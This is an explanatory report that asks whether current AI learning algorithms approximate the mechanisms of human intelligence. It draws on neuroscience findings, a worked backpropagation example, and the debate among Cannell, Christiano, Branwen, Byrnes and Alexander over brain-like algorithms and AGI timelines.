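# Do current learning algorithms approximate the mechanisms of human intelligence?

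## Background: brains, artificial networks and how each learns

Whether current learning algorithms approximate the mechanisms of human intelligence is an open question in neuroscience, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. One part of the question is how people come to do so many different things, most of which evolution cannot have prepared them for. The other is whether the procedures that train artificial neural networks work in roughly the same way as the brain's. Some researchers hold that the brain's general intelligence comes from a few basic learning mechanisms, and that today's artificial systems already have rough versions of them. Others conclude that these systems still lack something basic, because children learn so much from so little experience.

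Michael Nielsen discusses a more general form of this dispute in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. The motions of planets and comets looked like unrelated puzzles until Newton explained them with one law. Intelligence may have a similarly simple explanation, or it may consist of many mechanisms that evolved separately under different pressures. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky held the second view, partly because the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures. Nielsen is not persuaded by that argument, since different-looking regions could still develop from common principles, but he acknowledges that nobody has strong enough evidence to settle the question.

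### Neurons, synapses and the parts of the brain

The brain's basic working unit is the neuron, a cell that passes signals to other cells. NINDS's *Brain Basics*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, describes its three parts: branching dendrites that collect signals, a cell body, and an axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's own signal away. That signal is a brief electrical pulse, or spike, and the axon passes it to another cell at a synapse. When a spike arrives there, it releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and make the next neuron more active (at an excitatory synapse) or less active (at an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Most neuroscientists think this change is the main physical basis of learning.

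The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to four male brains and calculated that so small a sample puts the average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five female brains, using the same technique, gave 61 to 73 billion. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, perhaps 16 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of gray matter on the brain's surface where most of its information processing happens.

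The cortex is about 3 millimetres thick and has six layers. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), mapped one cubic millimetre of it, from tissue that surgeons had removed to reach a diseased area in an epilepsy patient. They found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Only about 16,000 of the cells were neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, so there were a little over 9,000 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, the roughly 16 billion neurons in the whole cortex would have something like 150 trillion synapses. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from a tiny sample of one patient's temporal lobe.

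Several deeper structures also matter for learning. The thalamus relays information to and from the cortex. The hippocampus helps form and retrieve memories; NINDS compares it to an indexer that sends memories to the cortex for long-term storage. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons around the thalamus that help start movements, and Parkinson's disease damages them. The cerebellum, a wrinkled ball of tissue at the back of the brain, coordinates movement and is active during practised skills such as hitting a tennis ball.

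The cerebellum, basal ganglia and cortex may learn in different ways. In *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, Doya proposed distinguishing them by how they learn rather than by whether they handle movement or sensation. He suggested that the cerebellum does supervised learning (from corrections), the basal ganglia do reinforcement learning (from rewards) and the cortex does unsupervised learning (from patterns in its input alone). Doya and two co-authors restated this theory in *Neural mechanisms of learning and control*. If it is right, the brain has a few basic learning mechanisms, and no single learning rule would describe them all.

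The classic candidate for the rule by which a synapse changes is Hebbian plasticity, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a synapse strengthens in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. Neuroscientists have found a good deal of plasticity that depends on local activity and its timing, but the brain's precise learning rule remains unknown (Etter, 2025, *The brain as a blueprint*). The comparison with artificial networks is therefore lopsided, because their learning rule is a known equation while there are only candidates for the brain's.

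### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network uses a small part of this design. Its units, also called neurons, hold ordinary numbers and send no spikes. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which plays the role of a synapse's strength. It then adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple curve or threshold. Units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. Etter points out that an artificial unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights, whereas a real neuron either excites or inhibits the cells it contacts.

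The designer of such a network chooses only a few things. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) lists them as the overall architecture, the learning rule and the cost function. The cost function, which AI researchers mostly call the loss, measures how wrong the network's output is as a single number. Training sets everything else by changing the weights to reduce the loss.

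The hard part of learning is working out which connections caused an error or a success, and so which to change and in which direction. This is called the credit assignment problem. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, by Whittington and Bogacz, gives the example of a child learning to name letters who gets one wrong and is corrected by a parent. The fault might lie in synapses in visual areas, in speech areas, in the associative areas between them, or in all of these, and the correction doesn't show which. Brains and artificial networks both face this problem because in both it is difficult to determine how a connection buried among many layers affects behaviour. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues explain this difficulty for the cortex in *Backpropagation and the brain*.

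### One step of backpropagation, by hand

Backpropagation is the standard way to do credit assignment in artificial networks. It passes the output error backward to compute each weight's share of it. The smallest network that shows how this works is a chain with one input $x$, one middle unit $h$, one output $y$ and two weights:

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h$$

Let the input be 1 and the weights 0.5 and 0.8. The middle unit then has the value 0.5 and the output is 0.4. Suppose the right answer, the target, is 1. The error $e$ is the output minus the target, which is −0.6. (Whittington and Bogacz subtract the other way round, which flips the error's sign and changes nothing else.) For the loss, take half the squared error:

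$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.6)^2 = 0.18$$

The next step is to find the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. One way to estimate it is to change one weight at a time and run the chain again. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the output to 0.408 and lowers the loss by 0.0048, to about 0.1752. Dividing that change in loss by the 0.01 change in the weight gives a gradient of about −0.48 for the first weight. This method needs a separate run for every weight, so a network with a trillion weights would need a trillion runs to make one update.

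Backpropagation gets the same numbers from calculus, in a single backward pass. It begins at the output, where the error is known, and works toward the input:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = e \cdot h = -0.6 \times 0.5 = -0.30$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = e \cdot w_2 \cdot x = -0.6 \times 0.8 \times 1 = -0.48$$

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. The learning rule multiplies each gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.548 and the second from 0.8 to 0.83. The output is now about 0.455 and the loss about 0.149. Training repeats this step on many examples until the loss stops falling.

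The gradient for the second weight needs only the output error and the activity of the middle unit, and both are available at that connection. The gradient for the first weight also contains $w_2$, the strength of a different connection further along. This difference matters a great deal for brains, because the first connection cannot compute its gradient from the output error and the activity of the two units it joins. For example, if the second weight is changed to −0.8 and the target to 0.2, the output becomes −0.4. The error is still −0.6, and the input and the middle unit have the same values as before, but the gradient for the first weight is now +0.48, so the weight has to go down instead of up.

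*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) begins with the same kind of linear network as the chain above, but with many units in each layer. In such a network, a middle unit feeds many others, and its error is the sum of their errors, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit. A computer can read these weights from memory, but a synapse has no obvious way to access the strength of synapses further on, which is one of the main reasons for doubting that brains use backpropagation.

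### How a language model learns

A language model is a large network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, its main training stage, it repeatedly predicts the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, as in the chain example, but for all the network's weights in one pass.

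According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger model has 1.6 trillion weights and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. No person hears or reads anything close to this much text. DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion weights are still only about a hundredth of the 150 trillion synapses estimated above for the cortex. That ratio is not a reliable comparison, though, because a synapse is a small chemical machine while a weight is one number, and because the model uses only 49 billion of its weights on any one token.

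After pretraining, developers usually train the model on demonstrations of good answers, and then by reinforcement. In K2-Horizon's version, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox for running code. A verifier scores the outcome, and the training procedure updates the weights to favour what worked. DeepSeek uses a method called group relative policy optimization, in which the model tries the same task several times and each attempt is scored relative to the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, before any rescaling. The update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

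The reward is a single number for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, so it carries far less information per token than the pretraining signal does. In these models, reinforcement learning changes where the teaching signal comes from, but backpropagation still turns that signal into a change for each weight. An animal might learn from rewards in much the way a model does, yet assign credit to its synapses by a quite different method.

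### Three levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr argued that any system that processes information can be described at three levels: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. His example was a cash register. A register and a child with a pencil both add up prices, so they match at the first level. If both start with the rightmost digits and carry, they also use the same procedure and differ only in hardware. A second child who counts up on fingers gets the same totals by a different procedure.

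Nudging and backpropagation are related in the same way as the register and the second child. Both methods produce the gradient, but by different procedures. So finding that a brain changes its synapses roughly along a gradient would not, by itself, show that the brain runs backpropagation. Likewise, the fact that brains are made of cells and computers of silicon is not evidence against a shared procedure. A claim about the *mechanisms* of intelligence is mostly a claim about the middle level, but much of the evidence that people offer for or against it comes from the other two levels.

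The two-weight chain also shows why no single test can answer this report's question. A chain with weights of 0.5 and 2 and a chain with weights of 2 and 0.5 both return every input unchanged, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. Yet for an input of 1, the middle unit's value is 0.5 in the first chain and 2 in the second. Knowing the weights would not reveal the learning rule either, because slow nudging can reach practically the same weights as backpropagation. The amount of practice a learner needs is a separate matter, because it depends on the starting point. A chain that starts with weights of 0.95 and 1 has a loss of only 0.00125 on the original problem before any learning. Saxe and colleagues likewise treat behaviour, the course of learning and internal representations as separate comparisons, each with its own pitfalls.

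The tests are therefore ordered so that each rules out an objection to the next. The first step is to state which version of the claim is being tested. The second is to separate what people learn from what they are born with, since inborn skills should not count as evidence for any learning rule. The next question is whether brain circuits could compute what backpropagation computes, followed by whether recordings from real brains contain the error signals that this computation needs. Reward learning is tested separately, against recordings of neurons that release the neurotransmitter dopamine, because the theory of reward learning makes unusually precise predictions. Internal representations are compared after the learning rules because, as the two chains show, similar representations can develop in different ways. The tests of data begin with a count of how much people and models take in.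 They then compare learners that start with similar knowledge, because the count alone can't separate the effect of a good learning rule from that of prior knowledge. The last test is continual learning. People keep learning new tasks for decades without losing most of the old ones, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developers release it.

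## State which version of the claim is being tested

The claim that current learning algorithms approximate the foundational mechanisms of human intelligence could mean at least four things. It could mean that brains and artificial networks assign credit to their connections in similar ways. It could mean that they optimize similar objectives, mainly prediction and reward. It could mean that they arrive at similar representations, the patterns of activity that encode an input. Or it could be a claim only about ability, that current methods will match people's general learning ability given enough computing power and data. As Cronin (2014) points out in *It works like the brain. So?*, a system can be like the brain in many ways, and only a fraction of them will prove important.

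### Four claims and what would count against them

The claim about credit assignment belongs to Marr's middle level, the procedure. It can be true even if no brain runs backpropagation, because it depends on the direction in which learning changes the connections. Each update is a vector with one coordinate per connection. A small enough step lowers the error if the update is within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would produce, and raises it if the angle is larger.

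The two-weight chain described earlier gives an example. With weights of 0.5 and 0.8, an input of 1 and a target of 1, backpropagation changes the two weights in proportion to 0.48 and 0.30. A cruder rule, which has no access to the second weight when it updates the first and treats it as 1, changes them in proportion to 0.60 and 0.30. The directions of the two updates differ by only about 5 degrees, and with a step size of 0.1 the crude rule cuts the loss from 0.18 to about 0.143. But if the second weight is −0.8 and the target is 0.2, backpropagation's changes are proportional to −0.48 and 0.30, while the crude rule's are still proportional to 0.60 and 0.30. The angle is now about 121 degrees, and the crude rule raises the loss from 0.18 to about 0.199. A rule that closely matches backpropagation in one situation may therefore fail in another, so a fair test has to cover many situations.

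Ninety degrees is also a lenient standard. Nudging each weight in turn eventually finds the gradient too, so a stricter definition would require the rule to find a good direction from about as little experience as backpropagation needs. To be foundational, the rule would have to drive most learning across most of the cortex, not just one skill or one structure such as the cerebellum. Evidence that synapses change during learning in ways unrelated to their effect on the error would count against the claim. So would evidence that neurons deep in a circuit receive only a single broadcast signal, but the animal still quickly learns tasks that depend on them.

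The claim about objectives concerns Marr's top level, which covers what a system computes and why. Here "approximate" means that learning reduces the same quantity in both systems, such as the error in predicting the next input. Almost any learner that improves can be described in hindsight as reducing some loss, so researchers have to name the quantity before they look for it. A group led by Kevin Nejad at the University of Oxford took a step toward this with a computer model in which the layers of the cortex learn by predicting their own input, much as a language model predicts its next token. Experiments can check the model's predictions, but the model shows only that cortex could work this way. Evidence that sensory cortex changes just as much after fully expected input as after surprises would count against the claim. The objectives would be foundational only if most human abilities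 grew out of them and inborn reflexes and drives played a smaller role.

Two learners that share the objective of prediction can still differ in whether a prediction automatically becomes an action. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on the brain's principles, describes this difference in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and the discussion below it. When a language model in pretraining sees that a certain remark follows a certain context, it becomes more likely to make that remark itself, because its predictions automatically become its actions. A person who hears Bob say something odd can learn to predict that Bob will say it again without ever saying it themselves.

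Representations also belong to Marr's middle level, because he grouped how a system encodes information with the procedure that processes it. The usual standard for "approximate" is an encoding score, which measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity on data not used for fitting. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports a finding by the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko's team that activity in different networks can be similar and can also resemble the brain's. Martin Schrimpf, who builds such models, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), where he sees a similarity at the level of single neurons. Such a match would be foundational only if the brain uses the matching patterns to produce behaviour. If an untrained network predicted the recordings equally well,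 the match would provide no evidence about learning.

The claim about scaling is also at the top level, and testing it requires a standard of human ability but no facts about brains. Byrnes's standard is demanding. A person who has never piloted a remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours, without anyone starting a research project or changing human biology. By contrast, he expects that developers who wanted an AI to run a restaurant would collect the emails and files of successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. By his standard, current methods reach human learning ability only when that extra work becomes unnecessary. Additions such as a long-term memory would be compatible with the claim if they supplemented today's training methods rather than replacing them. A long plateau would count against the claim. One commenter on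 Byrnes's post suggested that a new approach is probably necessary if language models cannot fully automate AI research by 2030 to 2032, when growth in computing power and fresh text should slow.

### The case that the main ideas are already known

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) defends a broad version of the claim. It argues against evolved modularity, the view of psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of inborn programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell's alternative has three main parts: a prior over possible models of the world, a reward system, and a general algorithm that learns from experience. He also allows a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple inborn circuits, but holds that everything else in the mind is learned.

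One of Cannell's reasons is that a genome can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons but not in a large brain, which has vastly more connections and about the same amount of genetic code. Evolution therefore has to build big regions by repeating a simple pattern. The human primary visual cortex has some 200 million neurons, and Cannell sees no reason why it should need more genetic instructions than any other region. He also cites evidence that areas of cortex can take over each other's work. Finally, he points to AI, where by 2015 general learning algorithms on fast hardware dominated tests of vision and speech recognition and had learned to play Atari games.

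Cannell also considered what would refute his hypothesis. He argued that showing people cannot learn some particular thing is not enough, just as an old Intel 486 chip is still a general-purpose computer even if some calculations would take it longer than a lifetime. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always assign an inconvenient inborn skill to the prior. Cannell saw this problem and answered that the prior should be extremely small, measured in bits, compared with what the brain learns, which turns a vague dispute about nature and nurture into one about quantities.

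Cannell's weakest argument is about the learning rule itself. He noted that many different learning algorithms develop the features found in cortex when they train on suitable sensory data, and he called this a computational proof that the brain uses one learning algorithm. This seems to weaken his conclusion rather than prove it, because if many algorithms produce the same features, we can't infer from finding those features in a brain which algorithm produced them. The result supports the claim about representations but doesn't bear on the claim about credit assignment. Cannell himself wrote that there was little consensus about how the brain does the equivalent of backpropagation.

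In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a narrower argument, that people should take seriously the possibility of "prosaic" AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and "prosaic" meant that building it would take no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%. He thought nobody had a convincing argument against it, and he noted that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required researchers to understand thinking first. His argument doesn't depend on how the brain works, so it supports only the claim about scaling. Christiano did not expect prosaic AGI to teach anyone much about intelligence, beyond the surprising fact that no new idea had been necessary.

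In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), Gwern Branwen makes the stronger claim that intelligence is to a considerable degree a solved problem. He argues that it results from using enough computing power to search possible programs for one that predicts or optimises well, where the best program is fairly long. Training a network is one such search, because each setting of the weights amounts to a different program. On this view, brains and language models search differently, but neither has a special mechanism beyond the search.

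Branwen argues against "architecture magic", his term for the idea that biological neurons have some near-perfect design. Researchers have proposed many biologically plausible learning rules since Hebb's in 1949, and in his account every one of them does worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. That comparison covers only the rules people have thought of. Branwen also argues that human brains look like scaled-up primate brains, with no major innovation that anyone has found. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, as suggesting that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". If Hinton is right, this supports the claim about scaling but weakens the claim about credit assignment, because a much better algorithm would be a different one.

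Branwen's essay is useful because he lists so much evidence against his own side. Models in pretraining need several orders of magnitude more data than people do, yet they seem to learn about as well as people on small, matched tasks. A language model can memorise a page of text after one pass, which almost no person can do, and people forget most of their childhood. Barely visible changes to an image still fool artificial networks but hardly affect people. Branwen suspects that current models memorise too much and generalise too little, and that much larger models trained on far less data would behave more like people.

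One of these anomalies concerns objectives. Even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people can, yet it falls far behind them on almost everything else. If human learning mainly improved next-token prediction, it would be strange for a system to beat people at it and still be so much less capable. Branwen suggests that perhaps people predict only the tokens that matter, but then the human objective is not the average loss over all tokens. He is also struck by how little deep learning has taught neuroscience, and thinks a current journal issue on the brain would look much the same if deep learning had never happened. This is some evidence against the view that brains and deep learning share a mechanism.

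### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes agrees with most of what Cannell says about the brain. He too describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and he thinks it accounts for most of human intelligence. They disagree about whether anyone has found that algorithm. Cannell sees deep learning as a working example of the same general method. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

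Byrnes infers that such a core exists from the fact that one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah, and from how little evolution changed between chimpanzees and humans. As evidence that the core remains undiscovered, he points to the dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, he argues, programmers could turn it into a simulation that sees, speaks and does science, but existing simulations are only toy models.

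The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Human history shows that some learning algorithm reaches general intelligence, but not that this algorithm differs in any important way from the ones already in use. Neuroscientists could remain confused even if there were no important difference.

Byrnes guesses that an AI with the right algorithm could train from scratch to human level on something like one consumer graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. This prediction separates his view from its rivals, because such a large efficiency gain shouldn't be possible if today's methods already approximate what the cortex does. He expects it to take 5 to 25 years to find the algorithm, so the failure to find it so far is only weak evidence against him.

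Byrnes also attributed language models' abilities almost entirely to imitating human text, and thought this limited them to existing human knowledge. One commenter asked whether reinforcement learning could get them past that limit, since a computer can check mathematical proofs, giving a clear training signal even for problems no person has solved. Byrnes replied that his argument would still work if he restricted the claim about imitation to models up to 2024, though he stood by the stronger version. His main example of what language models will never do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help, a task that has no test as quick and clear as a proof checker. When several readers objected that hardly any human could do this either, he answered that he meant it to illustrate how far there was to go, not to define AGI.

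*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It holds that claiming language models share the core of human cognition amounts to claiming that researchers have essentially found a grand unified theory of cognition, and that whoever makes such an extraordinary claim should have to prove it. This seems right for the claims about mechanism, but it is less convincing for the claim about scaling, which requires no theory of cognition, as Christiano's argument shows. The post also made a testable forecast that language models and similar AIs would not "do anything really interesting", such as inventing whole new scientific fields on their own.

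### What commenters said in reply

One commenter on Byrnes's post, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, objected that the cortex probably does roughly what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does: build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, the main gap is that language models have no equivalent of the structures below the cortex, and AGI would be a language model with some extra parts. Byrnes wrote elsewhere in the thread that AI researchers already know about the methods those structures use, such as learning from reward, and use them wherever they help.

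A second commenter doubted that anyone would recognise a familiar algorithm in the cortex even if it were there, because living neurons would have to implement it so differently. The commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's statement that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also noted that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as transformers and no better, and concluded that the design hardly matters and most progress comes from scale. Somebody else replied that these designs could share a bottleneck because they share an approach. Both readings fit the facts, and we would need a design that clearly departed from the others to tell which is right.

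A test of "the brain's learning rule" has to specify which circuit it means, because different kinds of conditioning depend on different structures. In another exchange, a reader argued that the cortex must work differently from artificial networks because it cannot learn a conditioned response, such as blinking at a tone that comes before a puff of air, while any artificial network can. Others pointed out that this holds for only the simplest case, which depends on the cerebellum. If there is a gap between the tone and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its frontal cortex. Learned fear depends mainly on the amygdala.

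Byrnes originally wrote that simulations based on a correct theory would be able to do everything the cortex can. A commenter objected that even a perfect simulation would do nothing impressive without years of experience and other people to learn from, just as a child raised without human contact does not grow up to do science. The failure of today's simulations therefore proves less than it seems to. Byrnes responded by changing his wording to say that programmers *could* turn a correct theory into such simulations. He still thought the right training environment would be fairly easy to build, and pointed to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical sign language without an existing one to copy.

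The most damaging reply may be about the word "simple", because an algorithm can be simple and still take a long time to find. One critic said that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which still took years of research. Another suggested that the core of the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Evolution improves things in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful on its own, and AI researchers may already have several of them. In that case, "do we have the brain's algorithm?" has no yes-or-no answer. A third reader countered that someone who copies a steam engine part by part may see nothing work until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually. Byrnes later studied how language models had become more efficient and reported that he stood by his post.

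### How far away a new paradigm would be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander takes a position between the two camps. If the sceptics are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, he asks, how new does it have to be? He compares AI methods to a family tree, with neural networks at the root in the 1950s, modern deep learning branching off around 2010 and transformers in 2017. If the most recent common ancestor of AGI and today's chatbots is deep learning, the new paradigm would be about as big a change as the transformer was.

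To estimate how long that would take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. One common version gives the chance that a wait of $t$ years so far will end within the next $s$ years:

$$P = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

Transformers were nine years old in 2026. Setting $s$ to 9 gives a chance of one half, and setting it to 3 gives 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. These results match his figures of three and five years. He concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should put the chance of a replacement by about 2030 at one in four.

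The formula uses no information about AI except the time since the last breakthrough, so its estimates are rough at best. A larger gap in the reasoning is that the next big advance might not be the one AGI needs, and if AGI takes two or three, the wait will be longer. Alexander also thinks AGI will probably use deep learning because it seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning algorithms on a computer. In giving that reason, he assumes part of what Byrnes disputes.

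But Alexander's estimate overlaps with Byrnes's 5 to 25 years, so a person can reject the claim that current algorithms resemble the brain's and still expect AGI fairly soon. They disagree mainly about the pace of progress. Alexander expects a new paradigm to take over where language models stop and improve at about the same rate. Byrnes expects the right algorithm to look unimpressive until it is almost finished, and then to pass human ability very quickly.

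### Two inferences that fail

The success of AI does not by itself show that it works like a brain. Chess is the standard counterexample. *Brains Planes Blimps and Algorithms*, a forum post, describes how hand-written programs beat grandmasters by searching through a tree of possible moves, which is nothing like what a brain does. Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, quotes a version of the opposing argument, that the most biologically inspired models perform best and that this is no coincidence.

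Language models are not an easy case for the argument either. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that a decade ago the most promising networks for language were recurrent ones, whose units feed back into themselves as the brain's circuits do. Transformers replaced them despite being less like a brain. Transformers have no such feedback loops or internal sense of time, and their central operation multiplies two sets of activities together, which would be awkward for neurons.

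Strong performance can still be evidence that a system shares the brain's mechanism. Suppose someone gives this a 30% chance and thinks a system that did share the mechanism would perform well 90% of the time. If a system with a different mechanism would perform well 60% of the time, good performance should raise the 30% to about 39%. If it would also perform well 90% of the time, the estimate should stay at 30%. The strength of the evidence depends on how many other mechanisms could produce the same performance. There is clearly at least one for chess, but nobody knows how many there are for the whole range of things that people can do.

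The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system must be limited because it works differently. Quanta Magazine quotes the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy as saying that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain, and that more biological detail would help. An artificial network does need five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single living neuron, but a designer can make up for that by adding more units, so it doesn't limit what the network can do. Chess is again a counterexample, since tree search won without being brain-like. Another article in The Transmitter reports that many scientists take the humanlike output of such alien systems as a sign that the biological details don't matter. Those details may not matter for the output, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the brain works the same way.

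A difference implies a limit when someone can name a task that depends on the missing part and show that the system has no other way to do it. The Transmitter gives an example that meets only the first condition. ChatGPT could not follow a request to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, because transformers have no internal clock, but it could get around the problem by running a short computer program.

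## Separate what humans learn from what they are born with

The claim that artificial networks share the brain's learning mechanism depends on the brain having a general one. If most human abilities came from separate inborn circuits, a learning algorithm would have little to approximate. Researchers usually look for a general mechanism in the cortex, because its tissue looks much the same across the areas that handle sight, hearing, movement and language.

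### One kind of circuit, or many

In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that neurons in the touch area of a cat's cortex form columns, narrow groups that run through the layers and respond to similar input. In 1978 he proposed that such modules process signals in a similar way everywhere in the cortex. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, an area handles vision or movement because of what it connects to. Jeff Hawkins later went further in a popular book on the brain, describing a "common algorithm" that every region performs. That still doesn't settle how the regions learn, since two areas could process signals alike but change their synapses by different rules.

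The cortex is less uniform than this picture suggests. Beul and Hilgetag (2015) point out in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* that the standard diagram of a cortical circuit comes from the primary visual cortex, which is an extreme case, with very densely packed cells and sharply separated layers. Most other areas have fewer cells and blurrier layers, and Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that the wiring stays the same when the structure varies so much. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that the density of spines, the tiny bumps on which neurons receive many of their synapses, hardly varies across a mouse's cortex but varies a great deal across a human's. Work on mice may therefore make the human cortex look more uniform than it is.

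Biologists also disagree about when the areas become different. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* describes two hypotheses. Under the "protomap" hypothesis, genes give cells an area identity from the start. Under the "protocortex" hypothesis, new neurons have no area identity until they receive signals, for example from the thalamus. Neurons in the future visual and prefrontal areas already differ soon after they form, which favours the protomap, but other cell types show no strong differences between areas. *Cortical Cartography* reports that the differences in gene activity also fade with age, except at the two ends of the cortex. Genes apparently lay out at least a rough map. The areas could still share a learning rule, just as the layers of an artificial network can differ in size and connections and all be trained by backpropagation.

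### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested whether new input could give a brain area a new function. They removed the normal inputs to the auditory part of the thalamus in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. This part of the thalamus then passed visual signals along its existing connections to the primary auditory cortex.

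In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together, in groups arranged around points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same kind of map in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. The neurons there were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The connections within the area had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot marked about 12 separate patches of connected cells in the rewired auditory cortex, about the same number as in normal visual cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The surgery had not touched these connections, so the new input must have reshaped them.

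Tuned neurons don't show that an animal can see, so the group also tested the ferrets' behaviour, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes. They rewired only one half of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left when a light was shown to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had taken it for a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

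The researchers then checked which pathway the ferrets were using. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that destroying the ordinary visual pathway on the rewired side made little difference, while destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the animals almost unable to respond to light but still able to respond to sound. The rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal. Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual, but the test can't show that, because it only records which of two trained responses they chose.

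The ferret results, often taken as proof of a general learning algorithm, also fit another explanation. Every cortical area might inherit one program for vision and another for hearing, with the type of input determining which one switches on. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, a forum essay that leans towards uniformity, compares cortical areas to stem cells, which start out alike and specialise according to their surroundings. The essay responds that people also get good at things like judging a position in the board game Go, for which evolution can't have supplied a program. Artificial networks learned to do this with the same general method that they use for images and speech. This shows that general learning algorithms exist, which makes it more likely that the cortex has one, though it could be different from the one the networks use.

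### The case against cortical takeover

Makin and Krakauer think neuroscientists have read far too much into experiments like these. They say a brain area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input and performs a computation it did not perform before, and this changes what the animal can do. By that standard, they find no convincing example at any age. They think that when one area seems to take over another's job, ordinary plasticity is strengthening connections and abilities that were already there.

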